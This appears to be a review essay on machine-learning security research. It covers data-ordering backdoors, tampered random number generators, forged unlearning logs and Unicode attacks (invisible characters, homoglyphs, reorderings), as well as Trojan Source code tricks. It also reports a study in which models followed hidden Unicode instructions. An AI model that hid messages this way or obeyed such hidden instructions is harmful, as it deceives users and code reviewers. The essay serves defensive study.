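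Readers of the blog suggested drawing the examples with a trusted sampler, seeded unpredictably. That would stop an attacker who controls only the random numbers, but not code further along that discards the requested batch and delivers another, as the published attack does. The training program would also have to verify that each example it receives is the one it requested. With both measures, the published attack should fail. The paper similarly recommends that developers be able to "show the provenance of randomness used to select batches and datapoints".

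Another reader proposed monitoring the accuracy or average pixel value of each batch. Sorted batches would probably stand out, but a few backdoor batches might not. The paper calls the attack "very stealthy" without testing it against this kind of monitoring.

Fixing the random seed would give an attacker little control over training, because a seed only selects one random data order out of many. One reader thought an attacker could slip a fixed seed into a software update and present it as an aid to reproducibility, and reviewers might well accept such a change. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five language models with 300 million parameters, trained with different data orders but otherwise alike, had a standard deviation of 0.0072 in their final loss. An order five standard deviations worse than average would raise the loss by less than 0.04. If the losses follow a normal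 distribution, finding such an order would take millions of training runs.

But mistakes with seeds do go unnoticed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports a bug, fixed with one line of code, that kept its seed setting from reaching the software that shuffles the data. As a result, runs with three different seeds had all used the same batch order.

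### Attacks through random number generators

Shumailov and Anderson, who co-wrote the data ordering paper, pursued the question of randomness further with Dahiya in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023). The paper attacks randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that a prediction is robust. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the class the model predicts most often. It then uses the size of the majority to calculate a radius around the input within which, with high probability, no adversarial example exists. This calculation assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution.

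The researchers modified a widely used random number generator to change the noise it produced. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, this inflated the certified radius by a factor of up to 81. A user would then trust predictions that an attacker could easily overturn.

The paper stresses that NIST's standard tests of random number generators miss the attack at their default settings. This is true of the subtler versions, but the factor of 81 comes from the crudest one, which makes all the noise positive. A version that was harder to detect reached a factor of 18 and more than doubled the radius for only 5 percent of images. Three of NIST's tests caught every modified generator when given a million bits. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for those tests, and the subtle versions mostly passed on samples of up to 100,000 bits.

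Dahiya and colleagues call for random number standards specific to machine learning, because randomised smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution, while cryptographers mainly need unpredictable ones. Continuous testing is impractical, since NIST's test suite takes hours to run. The threat has a precedent, as the US National Security Agency got a generator with a backdoor into an official cryptographic standard. The smoothing experiments concern noise added to a trained model's inputs, so they support the ordering paper's general warning about randomness but don't replicate its results.

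### Gradient matching and proof of unlearning

The backdoor attack relies on finding different data with nearly the same gradient. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a legal problem. Privacy law may require a company to remove a person's data from a trained model, a process researchers call unlearning. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but that is expensive, and a dishonest company might only pretend to have done it.

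A verifier can check a company's claim using a training log, an approach known as proof of learning. The log records the parameters at each step and the batch used to compute the next ones. The verifier repeats the steps and accepts the log if the results agree within a small tolerance, which allows for numerical differences between machines.

Thudi and colleagues showed how a company could forge such a log. The company keeps the original parameters and replaces every batch containing the person's data with another batch that has almost the same gradient. In tests with LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, the error was about 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,000. They conclude that neither the final parameters nor the log can prove unlearning, and that an auditor has to verify the procedure the company actually ran. Their definition of a valid log sets no limits on data order, so a model trained on maliciously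 sorted data could still have a valid log.

Larger batches made forging easier but weakened the white-box backdoor, probably because the average gradient of a large batch lies close to the average for the whole dataset. This makes ordinary batches easy to imitate and unusual ones, such as poisoned batches, hard to imitate.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) dispute how practical forging is. They measured the normal numerical differences between repeated runs. Replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times larger than these differences at two common levels of numerical precision, and 100 times larger at a third. Replacing a single example sometimes produced an error much closer to the normal differences. A verifier who knows these differences can therefore catch existing forgeries, but the tolerance is hard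 to set. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ suits one graphics card but would reject a genuine log from another, where runs can differ by 10⁻⁶.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the volume of data points that match a given gradient within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r counts certain directions in which the gradient hardly changes. If d − r is 100, halving ε divides this bound by 2⁵⁰. A forger would need highly unusual data, which an auditor could look for. As Thudi and colleagues recommended, *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs that a company ran the right computation. It also adds defences against two known forging methods.

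This doesn't rule out using clean data to plant a backdoor, because the attacker only has to move the model in roughly the right direction, while a forger has to match a gradient to within numerical noise.

### Newer models

Few researchers have tested order-only attacks since 2021, and no independent team appears to have repeated the original experiments. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their white-box attacker chooses up to 100 of the 60,000 training images and places them first, in an order meant to make some of the network's units permanently inactive. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04 percent instead of 95.93. They ran each setting once, and placing 50 images first did less harm than placing 20, so chance may explain much of the difference. When they instead added 200 artificial images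 to the training set, accuracy usually fell to between 86 and 88 percent, even though the software shuffled the data, so an attacker who can add data has little reason to reorder it instead, at least in this setting.

There appears to be no published test of a data ordering attack at the scale of current language models. The nearest evidence comes from training runs with random data orders. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the starting parameters and the data order. Training went much the same way in all but a few. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these models to study which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training, and found that data order may cause somewhat more variation than the starting parameters. An attacker would choose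 an order that almost never occurs by chance, so these results are weak evidence about the worst case.

The published attack would also need changes to work on a large language model. It uses the first epoch to collect data, but developers often train such models on most of their text only once. The attacker would need to have a copy of the data beforehand or reorder it in small portions as it arrived.

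## Bad Characters: text that looks unchanged to a reader but not to a model

*Bad Characters* describes attacks that alter the input to a finished model, unlike data ordering attacks, which leave every training example unchanged. The attacker changes only the codes a computer stores for the text, and the text looks the same on the screen. Boucher and colleagues demonstrated this by putting 1,000 invisible characters in the title of their own paper.

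### Stored text and displayed text

Computers store text as numbers. Most systems now follow Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called a code point. In 2021 it covered 143,859 characters, from Latin letters to emoji. To display a text, software looks up the code points and applies any control characters, which affect layout but have no visible shape. It then draws each remaining character in the chosen font.

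A language model normally processes text without drawing it on a screen. Software splits the stored characters into tokens, and many models replace anything outside their dictionary with a single "unknown" token. Different sequences of code points can produce the same picture, so a reader and a model can get different text from the same file.

### Four kinds of change

Some scripts need zero-width characters for formatting. If an attacker inserts one of these invisible characters into an English word, the reader sees the same word, but the model may receive an unknown token or the word in two pieces. In one of the paper's examples, a French translation model normally translates "And I think about my father" correctly. With two invisible characters in the sentence, one of them between "fat" and "her", the output contains "ma masse adipeuse", or "my fatty mass". With five, the output is little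 more than the French word for "and", repeated dozens of times.

Homoglyphs are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter a. The reader sees an ordinary word, while the model receives an unknown token or a spelling that was rare in its training data. When the researchers entered "paypal" into Google Translate, the Russian output was "PayPal". When they replaced the Latin a with a Cyrillic one, it returned the Russian word for "father".

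Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode has control characters that set the direction of a passage. In a reordering, an attacker uses these characters to store text in one order and display it in another. In one example, the reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored number, and the one in the French translation, is 4321.

For a deletion, the attacker adds a character followed by a backspace. Software that carries out the backspace displays the original text, but the model still receives the extra character. This is the least practical of the four changes. Most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the character codes straight to the model. According to the researchers' website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, deletions display as intended only in some settings.

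### How the attacker chooses the changes

The attacker in the paper has black-box access to the model and can make unlimited queries. The attacker picks one kind of change and a budget of up to five changes. An evolutionary search, similar to the one for sponge examples, then looks for the best places to make them. It starts with 32 random candidates and runs for up to 10 rounds. In each round, the search compares every candidate with a new one built from parts of other candidates and keeps the one with the better score.

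The score depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants wrong answers can measure how many single-character edits separate the new output from the normal one, or how close the output is to a chosen target. An attacker who wants slower answers measures the running time.

A budget of five changes alters the text by different amounts depending on the kind of change. Each homoglyph replaces one character, each deletion adds two, and each reordering adds ten control characters.

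### Results on eight models

Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services. The tasks were translation, detecting toxic comments, textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), finding names in text, and classifying the emotion in a sentence. Most experiments on open models used 250 to 500 sentences. Because of the cost, the researchers used only 20 sentences each for Google's and Microsoft's translators, and 50 for Google's toxicity detector.

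All eight models did worse on altered text, and more changes generally did more damage. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75 percent. On textual entailment, a single change greatly reduced accuracy.

The table shows targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The figures are the highest success rates with five changes.

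| Task | Possible targets | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment, attacker sees probabilities | 3 | 80.0 |
| Textual entailment, attacker sees only the label | 3 | 79.6 |
| Named entities | 4 | 90.2 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 79.2 |

The first two rows suggest that hiding its probabilities gives a service almost no protection. But some attempts would count as successes even without an attack. The researchers tried every label as a target, including the correct one, so about a third of the entailment attempts would succeed with no change to the text. The named-entity test counted a success if even one token received the target label, so a sentence that already contained a name of that type could pass unchanged.

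Invisible characters had no effect on three of the five open models, which were IBM's toxicity classifier and the models for named entities and sentiment. Boucher and colleagues think the software that prepares text for these models probably discards them. If so, ordinary text cleaning already stopped one of the four attacks on these models, perhaps unintentionally.

The attacks on speed at least doubled the translation model's running time. Reorderings slowed it most, probably in part because their control characters give the model more tokens to process. *Sponge Examples* achieved a larger slowdown by putting Chinese characters into Russian text, which a reader would have noticed.

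*Bad Characters* also compares its method with five earlier attacks that make visible changes, such as spelling mistakes. With ten changes, the success rates on textual entailment were similar, so the method's main advantage over those attacks is that readers don't see its changes. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method against systems that check claims against evidence. In its experiments, the search often altered the names and main verbs that mattered most to the claim.

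### Earlier uses of the same tricks

*Bad Characters* describes its attacks as the first on modern language models that are imperceptible and preserve meaning. This is wrong for invisible characters. Two months earlier, in April 2021, *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) described an attack that inserts zero-width characters into words. *Bad Characters* does not cite it. Pajola and Conti tested 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found 11 vulnerable, 8 of them strongly. In one case, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". Their method needs no search, because the attacker just alters the negative words.

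*BadNL* (2020), a paper on backdoors in language models, had already listed zero-width characters among its possible triggers. Criminals had used similar tricks for much longer. In July 2000, scammers imitated PayPal's web address by replacing its last letter with a capital I. In 2018, the developers of SpamAssassin, a spam filter, discussed zero-width characters found in extortion emails. Boucher and colleagues mention both cases and say that the designers of language systems seem to have ignored the problem.

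*Bad Characters* was broader than earlier work. It gave four kinds of change a single definition, used a search to decide where to place them, and tested them on several tasks and for two different goals.

### Search engines

A search engine that compares stored characters can miss a page whose text looks identical to the query. Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results. When they added 250 invisible characters to the phrase, they got none. They ran this single test before reporting the problem.

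The two teams then worked together on a larger study, *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), which describes how someone could use the effect for disinformation. The attacker publishes pages that praise an unproven drug, with invisible changes to its name, and posts the altered name on social media. Readers who copy that name into a search engine find mostly the attacker's pages. The attack only works on people who copy or click, because typing the name gives ordinary results.

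To test this, the researchers built a website with altered copies of articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English. They spent a year trying to get Google to index the whole site, but some pages never appeared. They searched for the normal titles of the 100 articles they used and recorded how often an altered copy stayed hidden.

On Google, two of the three invisible characters hid almost nothing, which suggests that Google already ignored them. The third hid every copy, as did homoglyphs and reorderings. Bing had little protection against any of the changes. Invisible characters and homoglyphs hid about 98 percent of the copies, and reorderings hid 77 percent. Deletions left visible traces in most browsers.

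These copies had changes throughout the text, so the attack looks stronger than it would with only a few changes. A separate test made one to nine changes at random positions in 100 ordinary questions. Three reorderings were enough to replace about nine tenths of Google's usual results.

The study also tested two chatbots that search the web, Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot, which used GPT-4. Heavy use of homoglyphs or reorderings changed 93 to 100 percent of the sources they cited, while the other changes affected 18 to 40 percent. Summarising models failed too, even when the attacker had prepared the text against a different model.

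### Filtering the text, or reading it from a picture

Developers can undo most of these changes before the text reaches the model. They can remove invisible characters, put reordered text into the order a screen would show, and carry out or reject deletions. Homoglyphs are harder to handle because a filter needs a table of look-alikes, and Unicode's character set is enormous. Crude filters can also damage genuine text because some Indic scripts and emoji depend on zero-width characters, as Graves (2026) points out in *Reverse CAPTCHA*.

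*Bad Characters* proposes a more general defence, which ignores the stored codes. Software draws the text as a picture, reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR) and passes the result to the model. In a test on the French translation model, this defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The defence also lowered the translation score for normal text by 6.2 percent, because the OCR software sometimes misread the text.

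That test was easier for the defence than a real attack would be, because the researchers had prepared the altered sentences against the unprotected model. An attacker who knew about the OCR step would target it instead. Two years later, most of the same team did so in *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023), using a similar search to add up to five accents and other small marks to the letters of a sentence. They attacked two models behind an OCR step, as well as a translation model that works from pictures of text and CANINE, a Google model that processes single characters. The table gives the scores out of 100.

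| System | Normal text | Five marks |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier behind OCR | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| English to French behind OCR | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| German to English from pictures | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering with CANINE | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Readers can see these marks, but the researchers argue that the attack doesn't need to be imperceptible as long as people still understand the text. They asked 194 people to judge whether 12 marked sentences were toxic, and between 80.4 and 99.5 percent answered correctly, depending on the sentence. The results support their argument, at least for short, simple sentences. But the researchers chose the examples by hand and didn't test the same sentences without marks, so the study can't show how much the marks reduced understanding.

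A filter again defeats this attack if it strips the added marks before the software draws the text. Stripping marks is acceptable for most English text, but in many languages accents distinguish one word from another. Where developers can't remove the marks, the paper recommends training the model on marked text, which has its own risks. OCR is therefore useful mainly in combination with filters, and the right filter depends on the language.

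### Trojan Source: the same trick in program code

In *Trojan Source* (2023), Boucher and Anderson applied reorderings to program code. Programmers reviewing code see the order displayed on the screen, but a compiler, which turns code into a working program, reads the stored order. Most compilers reject stray control characters in the code itself but allow them in comments and quoted text. An attacker can put them there to make a line look like different, equally valid code.

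In one of the paper's examples, a function appears to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but in the stored order a return command comes before the subtraction, so her balance remains 100. In another, a check that the user is an administrator appears on the screen, but the compiler treats it as part of a comment, so it never runs. The researchers produced working examples in 12 programming languages. The attack's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, also describes a homoglyph version that uses two functions whose names look almost identical.

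Here the machine processes the text correctly and the person is deceived, whereas in *Bad Characters* the model misprocesses text that the reader understands as intended.

The defence is simpler than for language models, since code rarely needs unfinished changes of text direction. Boucher and Anderson recommend that compilers reject these changes or warn about them, and that code editors make them visible. They spent 99 days informing the affected companies and projects before publication. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), says this led to fixes in dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories. The threat is still relevant to AI systems that write and run code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that when a person approves a command from such a system, the command that runs may differ from the one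 on the screen.

### Testing tools and hidden instructions

Developers can now test their models for these weaknesses with standard tools. TextAttack, a software library of attacks on language models, includes the four kinds of change and the paper's search method. garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities, uses the same four kinds to test whether small changes can weaken a model's refusals.

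Invisible characters can also carry a message. Graves used them to hide instructions in ordinary trivia questions and tested whether language models would follow those instructions. The attacks in *Bad Characters* disrupt the text but contain no instructions, so Graves's results don't measure how well newer models withstand them.

The March 2026 study covers 8,308 replies from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each hidden instruction was to give a particular wrong answer. When the models had no tools and no hint that the question contained hidden text, they followed the instruction at most 1.1 percent of the time. When they could run code but had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11 percent, depending on the model and the encoding. With both code and hints, it reached 98 to 100 percent in the most susceptible combinations.

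The high figures show that the models could decode the text when someone pointed them to it. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email normally can't add that hint to the model's instructions, so the lower figures better reflect the risk from such an attacker. Still, a rate near 11 percent would matter for an agent that reads many pages and can run code. Newer models have since replaced the five that Graves tested.
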